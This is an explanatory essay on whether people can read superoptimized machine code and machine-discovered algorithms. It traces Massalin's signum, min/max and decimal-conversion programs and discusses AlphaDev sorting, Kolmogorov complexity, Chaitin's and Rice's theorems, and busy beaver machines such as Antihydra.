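# Can people read superoptimized code and machine-discovered low-level algorithms?

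## What superoptimized code is and what it means to understand it

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* introduced the method and the name, and described the results as "convoluted bit-fiddling bearing little resemblance to the source programs". Later systems search using random changes, logical solvers or machine learning, and some of their output now runs in compilers and standard libraries. People can usually establish that such code is correct, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can work out why, or whether doing so becomes harder as the code gets longer.

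### Instructions, registers and flags

Programmers mostly write in languages such as C++, which a processor cannot run directly. A compiler translates the program into assembly, a readable notation for single processor instructions, and an assembler turns that into machine code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical assembly program as one that copies values from memory into registers (small storage cells inside the processor), works on them there and writes the results back to memory. There are only a few registers, so programs reuse them constantly, and a register that holds an input may hold a half-finished result two instructions later.

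A single instruction does something small, such as copying a value, adding two values or comparing them. Many instructions also change the flags, which are single bits that record something about the last operation. One flag records whether an addition produced a carry out of the top of the register, and others record the result of a comparison. Programs make decisions by reading flags, usually with a conditional jump, also called a branch, which continues the program at a different place if a flag has a given setting.

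Conditional jumps can be slow because a modern processor starts on the next instructions before it has finished the current ones. Which instructions come next depends on a result that may not exist yet, so the processor predicts which way the jump will go. Granlund and Kenner, in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, cite a warning from the maker of the Alpha processor that a wrongly predicted branch could waste ten cycles. Branchless code has no jumps, so every instruction runs whatever the input. It often uses the conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a flag has a given setting, to choose between values instead of between paths through the program. A good deal of superoptimized code is branchless, so it lacks the "if this, do that" layout that makes ordinary programs easy to follow.

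### Searching instead of improving

Ordinary compilers also optimize code, but they do it by applying known improvements one at a time. Bansal and Aiken's *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* gives a simple example of a peephole rule, which replaces a short instruction pattern with a better one. If a program copies register r1 into r2 and then immediately copies r2 back into r1, the second copy is useless and the compiler can delete it. Other improvements remove a calculation whose result is never used, or replace a multiplication with an addition. Somebody once wrote down a reason for each of these steps, so although the finished code may be dense, a reader could in principle retrace how it came about. Bansal and Aiken call conventional optimizers "code improvers" and say that they produce an optimal program only by accident.

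A superoptimizer searches whole candidate programs for the one that computes the right function and scores best on a cost function, so no chain of reasons leads from the old code to the new. *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) defines a superoptimizer by its search procedure, cost function and equivalence verifier. The definition also needs the target, which is the program the superoptimizer starts from and which defines what its output must compute.

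In a small example from Bansal and Aiken, two registers hold the numbers x and y, and the program must compute y − x − 1. The compiler produced three instructions, which subtract x from y, copy the difference into the register that held x, and subtract one. The superoptimizer found a two-instruction version that flips every bit of x and then adds y.

The designers define the search space by choosing the instructions, the registers and the maximum program length, and the space grows very fast as registers and length increase. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) uses four kinds of instruction, each acting on a pair of registers. With three registers, that makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible instructions, and so 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, programs of four instructions. Sorting three numbers takes four registers and eleven instructions, which already allows almost 10²⁰ programs.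 Embecosm, a software company, found in a feasibility study that memory accesses, loops and floating-point arithmetic were also hard for superoptimizers, largely because they make equivalence hard to verify. Most of the code that people have tried to read is therefore short and free of loops.

Cost can mean the number of instructions, the number of bytes or the running time. STOKE, the superoptimizer described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), estimates running time by adding up the average latency of each instruction. AlphaDev, the learning system built by Mankowitz and colleagues, scores programs by either length or measured running time. None of these cost functions includes legibility, so nothing in them favors a plain program over an obscure one with the same cost.

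A proof that a program is the shortest possible covers only the instructions that the search allowed. Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no program of fewer than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 14-instruction program that contains a loop, and a branchless 15-instruction program that looks up each number's destination in a small table.

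### Testing and proving

The remaining part is the correctness test. *EPSO* (2025), a paper on superoptimizing programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, states the standard requirement that two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. No algorithm can decide this for arbitrary programs, as *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) notes. It can be decided for loop-free code on registers of fixed size, but trying every input is impractical. Two 32-bit numbers can take 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, and at STOKE's rate of just under 500,000 tests a second, testing a single candidate on all of them would take more than a million years.

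Superoptimizers therefore run each candidate on a small set of inputs and discard it at the first wrong answer. This takes little compute and removes nearly all candidates, but one that survives may still be wrong. Bansal and Aiken used 18 test inputs, one all zeros, one all ones and 16 random, and found a number of instruction sequences that passed every test but were not equivalent to their targets. One cause was that two random 32-bit values are almost never equal, so random tests rarely cover cases where a program has to detect equality.

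To prove that two programs are equivalent, the system translates both into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The solver checks whether any input makes the two outputs differ. If none does, Sasnauskas and colleagues explain, the programs are equivalent; if one does, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Many systems then add the counterexample to the test inputs and continue searching. Proofs are slower than tests, so STOKE tries a proof only on candidates that have passed all the tests. Schkufza and colleagues measured well below 100 proofs a second on their benchmarks.

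Even a proof of equivalence depends on what counts as output. In the y − x − 1 example, the original three instructions overwrite y but the two-instruction version doesn't, so they are equivalent only if the rest of the program never reads that register again. Bansal and Aiken's system records which registers later code still needs and compares only those registers and memory.

What comes out of a successful proof is a guarantee about every input. It contains nothing that a programmer would recognize as a reason.

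### Four instructions that put two numbers in order

The compare-and-swap, which takes two numbers and puts the smaller one first, is a good example of what a reason looks like. Ullrich and Hack build it from four branchless instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Below, registers a and b start with the inputs 5 and 2, and s is a spare register. Each instruction names its destination first, as in Ullrich and Hack. Mankowitz and colleagues use the opposite order, and this difference is a common source of confusion.

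| Instruction | Effect | a | b | s | "Greater" flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| mov s, a | copy a into s | 5 | 2 | 5 | – |
| cmp a, b | compare a with b | 5 | 2 | 5 | on |
| cmovg a, b | if the flag is on, copy b into a | 2 | 2 | 5 | on |
| cmovg b, s | if the flag is on, copy s into b | 2 | 5 | 5 | on |

With inputs 2 and 5, the flag stays off, so both conditional moves do nothing and the numbers remain where they were. The same happens when the two numbers are equal.

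The code only copies and compares values. It does no arithmetic and contains no constants, so its behavior depends only on the order of a and b. Three test runs (a greater, b greater, both equal) are therefore enough for a proof covering all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

Testing sorting code of this kind on every ordering of distinct numbers can miss errors that occur with equal numbers, although Ullrich and Hack argue that such testing suffices. A five-step program provides a counterexample: compare a with b; if a is less, copy a into s; if a is greater, copy b into s; if a is greater, copy a into b; finally copy s into a. It sorts 5 and 2 correctly, and 2 and 5 as well. Given 4 and 4, it copies nothing into s, so a ends up with whatever s held before. Neri's benchmark for sorting three numbers tests 13 ordering patterns, six with distinct numbers and seven with ties.

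### Four grades of understanding

People say that they "understand" a piece of code when they mean quite different things, and it helps to separate four of them.

Code is *checked* when someone knows it is correct. The three test runs show that the compare-and-swap is correct, and a solver could show it too. Neither method requires anyone to look at the instructions.

Code is *traced* when someone has followed it step by step, as in the table for 5 and 2. Tracing requires knowing what each instruction does, and for a few instructions it takes minutes. The reader may understand every step and still find that the result looks like a coincidence. For example, flipping the bits of x and adding y gives y − x − 1. With x = 5 and y = 9, flipping the bits of 5 gives −6, and adding 9 gives 3, which is also 9 − 5 − 1.

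Code is *explained* when an idea accounts for it. For the bit-flipping program, the idea is that a number plus its own bits flipped is a row of ones, which processors use to represent −1. Flipping the bits of x therefore gives −1 − x, and adding y gives y − x − 1, for every x and y. For the compare-and-swap, the idea is that an exchange overwrites one number before moving the other, so the program has to save a copy first; the comparison then decides whether the exchange happens. A fair test of an explanation is whether a reader can use it to predict what happens when someone alters the code. From the compare-and-swap explanation, a reader can predict that without the first instruction, which saves the copy in s, the program would turn 5 and 2 into 2 and whatever s held before. The 5 would be lost unless s already held it.

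Code is *generalized* when a person can extend it to new cases. The easy extension here is to put the larger number first by using a conditional move that acts on "less" instead of "greater". A harder one is to work out when the copy at the start is unnecessary. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) showed in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* that a compare-and-swap inside a longer sorting routine doesn't need the copy if a register already holds the same value from an earlier step. They turned this into a condition that a solver can check and applied it to routines for up to 128 numbers, whereas AlphaDev's examples had stopped at eight.

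A superoptimizer by itself produces code at the lowest of these grades, and sometimes only code that has passed its tests. Its results also tend to be specific. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) observes that superoptimizers find concrete rewrites for fixed fragments with fixed constants. Inferring a reusable rule from one of these rewrites is a separate step, which the paper tries to do with language models. Bansal and Aiken also acknowledge that their system may need several rules where a person would write one.

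### Judging how much work an explanation took

Papers on superoptimized code hardly ever record how many hours anyone spent reading it, so the effort has to come from indirect signs.

The most direct measure is the length of the explanation. Explaining the bit-flipping program takes one identity, and Massalin explains a four-instruction program in one paragraph. Length is only a rough measure, because conference papers have page limits and are written for readers who already know the instruction set.

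Another sign of how hard a program is to understand is the number of people and papers it took to explain it. The explanation was probably easy to find if the discoverers included it in the paper announcing the program, and probably harder if other researchers had to write their own papers. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp needed 15 pages for their general account of AlphaDev's shortcuts. The count also depends on fame, because a result in *Nature* attracts more readers than an equally odd instruction sequence in a compiler's source code.

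The time between a discovery and its explanation is easy to look up, but it can mislead about how hard the code was to explain. AlphaDev's routines appeared in June 2023 and the general account in 2024, which puts an upper limit on how hard they were to explain. A gap of twenty years would not show that an explanation was hard to find, because perhaps nobody tried for most of that time.

Finally, some superoptimized code is published without an explanation. Cox's blog post *Superoptimizer* (2008), which shares its title with Massalin's paper, prints three instructions that compute the sign of a number but does not say how they work. An author may leave out an explanation because the code seems too obvious, too obscure, or not worth the space. These omissions matter most when there is a lot of code. Bansal and Aiken's system learned about 3,000 rules for making code smaller and 2,100 for making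 it faster. Their paper prints a sample of seven and discusses two of those in detail, although the system had used a solver to check every rule in its database for equivalence.

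## What theory says about reading the shortest programs

Bansal and Aiken left most of their rules unexplained, possibly because a program shortened as far as possible has nothing left in it to explain. The mathematics of shortest programs seems to offer only limited support for that view. It includes several theorems about what nobody can work out from a program's text, but most of these results concern programs with loops and unlimited memory, which superoptimizers rarely produce.

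### Programs that nothing can shorten

The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A string made of "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is low. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

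The exact figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Anyone can convert a program from one language to another by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program.

A shortest program is nearly incompressible. Suppose p is a shortest program for some string, and a shorter program q prints the text of p. Then the program "run q, then run whatever it prints" also produces the string. This program is c bits longer than q, where c is the constant number of bits needed to encode the "run whatever it prints" part. Since no program for the string is shorter than p, q can be at most c bits shorter than p.

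### Incompressible code and simple ideas

This leads to an argument that shortest programs are unreadable. People cope with long programs largely by noticing repetition, because they can skip over a pattern they have already understood. But a program that repeats a long stretch of code could be shortened by defining that code once and calling it twice. Similarly, a formula could replace a table of constants that follow a pattern. A shortest program has no such savings left to make, so understanding the first half gives a reader little help with the second. By this argument, the work of reading should grow at least in proportion to the program's length.

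But superoptimizers minimize instruction count or processor time on one machine, not description length. A loop-free program cannot reuse a piece of its own code, so it has to write out a recurring pattern each time. A branchless sorting routine consists largely of the same compare-and-swap applied to different registers, and a decimal converter that Massalin's superoptimizer found also has repeated structure. Instruction count also differs from description length because an instruction that contains a 64-bit constant counts the same as one that copies a register.

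The size of the constant c also matters. A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible for a program of a million bits, but it may exceed the length of a four-instruction program, in which case the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

Even an incompressible program can rest on a simple idea. A compressed version has to reproduce the program bit by bit, but an explanation can be longer than the program and can rely on what the reader already knows. No one is likely to shorten the two instructions that compute y − x − 1, but the identity behind them explains why they work for every input. The shortest program that prints a million digits of π is probably a compact implementation of some formula, and a mathematician who recognized the formula would understand the program.

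### Two limits on what anyone can prove

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. There are infinitely many elegant programs, since every possible output has at least one. Chaitin proved that any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, can prove only finitely many programs elegant, provided it never proves a program elegant when it isn't.

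The proof uses a program B that goes through the system's proofs one by one, looking for a proof that some program longer than N bits is elegant. N is a number slightly larger than B's own length in bits. Such an N exists because writing N into B takes only a few digits. If B finds such a proof, it runs that program and prints its output. B then produces the same output and is shorter, so the program isn't elegant. The system therefore contains no such proof, and it can prove only finitely many programs elegant, because only finitely many have N bits or fewer.

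This doesn't contradict the brute-force proof by Mankowitz and colleagues that sorting three numbers takes at least 17 of their instructions. That search covered a finite set of programs, and a computer could check whether each one sorted correctly. Chaitin's theorem applies when the competing programs may contain loops, because some may run so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever print anything.

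By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Sorting a list correctly is one such undecidable property. For any program P whose halting is in doubt, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input by a standard method. Q sorts correctly if P halts and never returns if P runs forever. A procedure that could always recognize correct sorting programs would therefore reveal whether P halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

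The same construction works for any property that some program has but a program that never returns an answer lacks. If the never-returning program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead. Computing the same function as a given target is one such property, so no equivalence check can handle all programs. The theorem also rules out a mechanical method for predicting what every altered program would do, though a particular program may still be understandable.

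### Loop-free code is decidable but costly to check

Neither obstacle arises for loop-free code on registers of fixed size. A program of 20 instructions without jumps stops after 20 instructions, and its inputs can take only finitely many values. Each output bit is a fixed logical formula of the input bits. When two numbers are added, for example, the lowest bit of the sum is 1 when exactly one of the numbers' lowest bits is 1, and the next bit also depends on the carry. Given enough time, a solver can therefore always determine whether any input makes two such programs give different outputs.

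Each added input bit doubles the number of possible cases. Solvers avoid examining most of them, but formulas that involve multiplication can still take too long to solve. The standard version of the solver's problem is 3-SAT, in which each condition mentions three yes-or-no variables. For 27 years many computer scientists assumed the exponential time hypothesis, that the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved it. The result makes no difference to anyone checking machine code today, because Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026).

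Loops make it harder to predict what a program will do, even on a real processor. Four 64-bit registers can hold 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values. A program that uses only those registers must either stop or return to an earlier combination at the same instruction, after which it repeats forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle, but the check could take longer than anyone could wait. With unlimited memory, halting is undecidable in general.

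### The five-state busy beaver

The busy beaver problem shows how short a looping program can be and still resist analysis. Tibor Radó posed it in 1962 for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that work on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. A machine has a few states, and for each state a small table lists what to write in the current cell, which way to move and which state to enter next. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros.

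Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the following five-state machine in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps.

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
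| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

Tracing a few dozen steps by hand is easy and reveals almost nothing. Brubaker recounts in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that four years later, in 1993, the mathematician Pascal Michel proved that the table carries out a short calculation. It starts with x = 0 and repeatedly checks the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3; if it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3; if it is 2, the machine halts. The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on. The fifteenth is 12,284, which leaves remainder 2, so the machine stops. The run is long because none of the first fourteen values happened to leave remainder 2. About a third of all numbers do, so a typical run would end after about three values.

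A collaboration finally proved in 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are nearly 17 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. The collaboration cut these to 181,385,789 by filling in an entry only when a machine reached it and by skipping machines that differed only in the names of their states. Programs called deciders then settled nearly all of the rest. A typical decider looks for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting tape, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever, without anyone having to look at the machine.

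No decider worked on the final 13 machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. Another, Skelet #17, has a table with ten entries, but it required a separate article and a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had singled out most of these machines in 2003 with a program of about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. He listed 43 machines as unsolved, and each of the final 13 was either on that list or among those he said he had solved by hand.

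The final proof is about 38,000 lines long, including the individual proofs, and runs in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. Hundreds of people took part in the discussions that led to it. The enumeration also runs inside Coq, so nobody has to take it on trust that every machine was included. When Allen Brady published the four-state value in 1983, he had examined the last machines through printouts and reported that he had "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. The Coq proof gives far stronger assurance for more than 181 million programs, but for nearly all of them, no one knows an idea behind the program beyond the pattern a decider found. People had to explain the thirteen because no other method worked.

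### Six states, where an explanation isn't enough

People can work out what a six-state machine does and still not know whether it halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* describes the best-known example, a machine whose table has eleven filled entries. A contributor called mxdys reported its erratic behavior on 28 June 2024, and Racheline, another contributor, worked out its rules soon afterwards. The proof of the rules fits on about a page. In effect, the machine starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies it by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It also keeps a counter, adding 2 for every even number and subtracting 1 for every odd one, and halts if the counter reaches −1. It therefore halts only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

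If evens and odds turned up like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a point per number on average. Simulations of 2³⁸ numbers, about 275 billion, have taken it above 2³⁷, and under the coin-toss model the chance that it ever falls back to −1 is less than one in 10^28,000,000,000. But the numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved that they behave as if they were. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing any odd number x with 3x + 1 always leads to 1. Brubaker points out that the resemblance is looser than popular accounts suggest, since solving either problem wouldn't automatically solve the other.

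A solver can certify a superoptimizer's output before anyone understands why it works. For Antihydra, the situation is reversed. A complete account of how it works fits in a few lines of Python, but nobody knows whether it halts. A person can also deliberately write a readable program with the same difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in standard set theory. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof within the theory can show this.

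Late in 2026 the six-state value was still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that on 30 October mxdys's list contained 1,303 undecided machines, or 608 if equivalent ones count once. The wiki also gives an informal count of 998. Some progress now comes from AI. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that simulates a machine, compresses its tape into repeated blocks and uses a language model to propose arithmetic rules for how the blocks change. The system then tests the rules against further simulation and proves them in Lean, another proof checker. It never analyzes the machine's table. It found exact rules similar to Antihydra's for eleven machines that nobody had analyzed before. Nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven halts.

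These machines now run too long to follow step by step. The current six-state champion runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps before halting, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. Harland (2026), in *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)*, concludes that such numbers are too large for manual checking, and instead uses proved patterns that replace huge numbers of steps with one. This is possible because the tapes are often very regular. One of Harland's examples halts after about 10^36,536 steps and leaves a 1, then "110" repeated X times, then 11, where X has 18,268 digits.

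The figures from Blanchard and colleagues also allow a rough test of whether longer programs are harder to analyze. Of the roughly 33 billion machines in the six-state enumeration, about 2,000 had needed individual proofs by September 2025 and about 1,214 were undecided. Together they make up about one machine in 10 million, compared with one in 14 million for five states. Better deciders may have held the six-state figure down, but on these numbers an extra state hardly changed the share of machines that needed special attention. The hardest cases did become much harder, since researchers eventually settled all thirteen five-state holdouts with proofs, while some six-state ones seem to need new mathematics.

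Brubaker observes that the most notable five- and six-state machines all have fairly simple descriptions, although some researchers had expected the longest-running ones to be "spaghetti code" with no such description. This is encouraging for people who want to read strange code, but a machine often becomes notable because somebody managed to describe it. Past forecasts in this field have also been too pessimistic. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues now make the same prediction about six states, following what they call a long-standing tradition.

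A reader of superoptimized code has two advantages over a busy beaver hunter. The code usually has no loops, and its target shows what it is supposed to compute, whereas nobody designed Antihydra to compute anything. Neither advantage guarantees a short explanation. The theorems set limits for the worst programs of a given kind. No theorem predicts how much work it takes to explain the code a search typically returns, or how that work changes between five instructions and fifty, so people have only been able to find out by reading the code.

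## Massalin's superoptimizer and its first successors

Massalin had to read superoptimized code to trust it, because the 1987 system tested its results but could not prove them correct. Massalin's paper explains several of the programs the system found, nearly all of which have fewer than ten instructions.

### Every program, shortest first

The superoptimizer took a machine-language program for the Motorola 68020 processor as its target. Massalin chose a subset of the processor's instructions, and the system generated every combination of them, starting with single instructions, then pairs, then triples, until one matched the target.

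An early version of Massalin's superoptimizer compared programs exactly, by writing each output as a logical formula of the input bits and checking the formulas term by term. A single addition could produce about 2³¹ terms. This version tested 40 programs a second, enough to find programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then switched to testing candidates on chosen inputs. For the sign function, these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every integer from −1024 to 1024. The first three eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input unchanged. The new version tested 50,000 programs a second.

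The system also skipped candidates containing a sequence that a shorter one could replace, such as making the same copy twice in a row. Skipping them could not make the search miss the shortest program, because none of them could be the shortest.

Massalin reported programs of 12 instructions after several hours on a 16 MHz machine. The instruction set must have been very small. Shape of Code (2012), a blog about software, puts it at 15 or so types of instruction. Even with only one choice of registers for each type, there are 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible programs of 12 instructions, and testing them all at 50,000 a second would take 82 years. At that rate, a five-hour search covers about 900 million programs, which allows fewer than six choices for each of the 12 instructions. Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001), in *Denali*, a report on a rival superoptimizer, called the method "glacially slow" and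 thought it was limited to programs of around half a dozen instructions. The longest program in Massalin's paper, apart from one built in stages, has ten instructions.

### The sign of a number in four instructions

Massalin's main example is signum, a function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Sun's C compiler turned it into nine instructions. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight, including comparisons and jumps, and that a clever one could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

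In the table, the input x starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1. Instructions with an x in their names also add or subtract the carry flag. Massalin writes the destination last.

| Instruction | Effect | x = −7 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | double d0; its old sign bit becomes the carry | d0 = −14, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| subx.l d1,d1 | put d1 − d1 − carry into d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
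| negx.l d0 | put 0 − d0 − carry into d0 | d0 = 13, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | put d1 + d1 + carry into d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The starting value of d1 doesn't matter, because the second instruction subtracts it from itself. That leaves −1 in d1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise. The third instruction computes a negation, but the program uses only the carry, which is now 1 if the input wasn't zero. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive number.

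Massalin explains that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero, but the most negative 32-bit number, −2³¹, needs a separate explanation. Doubling it leaves zero in d0, because its only 1 bit moves out of the register. The program still works because the carry from the earlier steps makes the third instruction compute 0 − 0 − 1, which sets the carry again. None of the listed test inputs covers this case.

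The same explanation applies to the Intel 8086, for which the superoptimizer found a three-instruction signum. Massalin prints it without comment. The first instruction fills register dx with copies of the input's sign bit, giving −1 or 0. The second negates the input and sets the carry flag if the input wasn't zero, and the third doubles dx and adds the carry. The calculation is the same but takes one instruction fewer, because the 8086 can copy the sign in a single step.

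Embecosm's *Superoptimization* (2014) uses signum as its opening example, and it too illustrates the code by working through three cases step by step. Embecosm writes that how the instructions reach their result "is not obvious".

### Choosing a value with a mask

The program that finds the smaller of two unsigned numbers also has four instructions. It starts with X in d0 and Y in d1 and leaves the answer in d0.

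| Instruction | Effect | X = 3, Y = 10 | X = 10, Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub.l d1,d0 | subtract Y from X; the carry is 1 if Y is larger | d0 = −7, carry 1 | d0 = 7, carry 0 |
| subx.l d2,d2 | put d2 − d2 − carry into d2 | d2 = all ones | d2 = all zeros |
| and.l d2,d0 | keep only the bits of d0 that are 1 in d2 | d0 = −7 | d0 = 0 |
| add.l d1,d0 | add Y | d0 = 3 | d0 = 3 |

Register d2 is a mask. A bitwise AND with all ones leaves a number unchanged, and a bitwise AND with all zeros clears it. The program computes X − Y, uses the mask to keep or clear it, and adds Y, which gives X or Y. Any condition that can produce all ones or all zeros can choose between two values this way, not just the test for a minimum.

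The maximum program replaces "and" with "or" and adds the carry at the end. If Y is larger, "or" turns d0 into all ones, which is −1, and adding Y and a carry of 1 gives Y. Otherwise d0 still holds X − Y, the carry is 0 and the sum is X. A six-instruction program computes both the minimum and the maximum. It keeps the masked difference in d2, so that either d0 or d2 holds X − Y and the other holds zero. It then adds Y to each.

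Massalin's absolute-value program starts by making a mask from the sign, as signum does. If the number x is negative, the program flips all its bits, which gives −1 − x, and then subtracts −1, which gives −x. The two-instruction program for y − x − 1 uses the same bit-flipping identity. The absolute-value program has five instructions, more than the usual test, jump and negate, but Massalin expected it to run faster on some processors where jumps are slow.

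These repeated patterns interested Massalin more than the individual programs. Massalin lists making a mask from the sign and selecting by mask among the ideas that "come up consistently", and describes the main benefit as a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms that programmers could combine into near-optimal programs. The idioms also help readers, since someone who understands the mask in the minimum program will find it easier to read the next program that uses one.

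### Decimal digits, two and then eight at a time

Binary-coded decimal stores each decimal digit in its own four bits. The number 47 is stored as hexadecimal 47, which equals 4 × 16 + 7 = 71 when read as an ordinary binary number. A converter to binary therefore has to turn 71 into 47.

The obvious method is to separate the two digits, multiply the 4 by ten and add the 7. The superoptimizer found six instructions that do the conversion without separating out the 7 or multiplying. They copy the number, clear everything in the copy except the upper digit, which leaves 64, and shift the copy right by three places, which leaves 8. Then they subtract the 8 from the original three times, giving 63, 55 and 47.

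Massalin explains this in a few lines of algebra. If the upper digit is H and the lower digit is L, the stored number is 16H + L, and the program must convert it to 10H + L by subtracting 6H. Shifting 16H right by three places gives 2H, and subtracting 2H three times removes 6H.

The eight-digit converter has 18 instructions and is the longest program Massalin's system produced. Its first six instructions are those of the two-digit converter, except that the constant now picks out the upper digit in each of four bytes. They turn the digits 12345678 into four bytes holding 12, 34, 56 and 78. The four conversions don't interfere because no byte falls below zero, so none has to borrow from its neighbor.

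The next eight instructions join neighboring bytes. Two bytes A and B together represent 256A + B, but the result should be 100A + B, so the program subtracts 128A and 32A and adds 4A (256 − 128 − 32 + 4 = 100). The register now holds 1234 in its upper half and 5678 in its lower half. The last four instructions multiply the upper half by 55,536 and subtract the product, because each unit in the upper half represents 65,536 but should represent 10,000. Torek's Usenet post *ASPLOS* (1988), which lists Massalin's programs, gives 55,536 in hexadecimal, as d8f0.

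A single idea explains all 18 instructions. The number is in the wrong base, so each stage subtracts the upper part times the difference between its current place value and the correct one. These differences are 6, 156 and 55,536. A reader can extend the method to sixteen digits in a 64-bit register by adding one more stage, which subtracts the upper half times 2³² − 10⁸, or 4,194,967,296.

Massalin generated the 18 instructions in three pieces rather than in one search, so they are weaker evidence than they look that longer superoptimized code can stay readable. If a 12-instruction search took five hours and each further instruction multiplied the time by 5.6, a search for all 18 would have taken about 18 years. The superoptimizer found the instructions for each stage, but the division into stages, which makes the program easy to follow, came at least partly from Massalin. A single search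 for the whole function might have found a shorter program with no stages.

### Multiplying and dividing by constants

Massalin spent two weeks searching for programs that multiply by a constant. The programs averaged five instructions for constants below 40, and mostly needed six or seven for constants in the hundreds and between seven and eight for those in the thousands. To multiply x by 29, the program shifts, adds and subtracts to form 16x, 15x, 30x and then 29x. The seven-instruction program for 625 forms 4x, 5x, 40x, 39x, 624x and then 625x. It takes longer to trace than the program for 29 but uses the same techniques.

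Granlund and Kenner later showed that some of these programs weren't the shortest. Massalin's search had left out an instruction normally used for calculating memory addresses, which can also multiply by 3, 5 or 9. Since 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, four of these instructions multiply by 625, and two more copy the number into and out of the right kind of register, for a total of six instructions instead of seven. Someone who notices the factors of 625 can write this program without running a search.

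The superoptimizer's program for dividing every 32-bit number by a constant was too long to be faster than the processor's own divide instruction. The search found only multiplication by the reciprocal, and no clever combination of arithmetic and logic. Massalin took this as confirmation that division is inherently slow on the processors considered. An exhaustive search supports such a claim better than a programmer's failure to find a trick, though only for the instructions and program lengths it covers. Compilers now routinely replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift.

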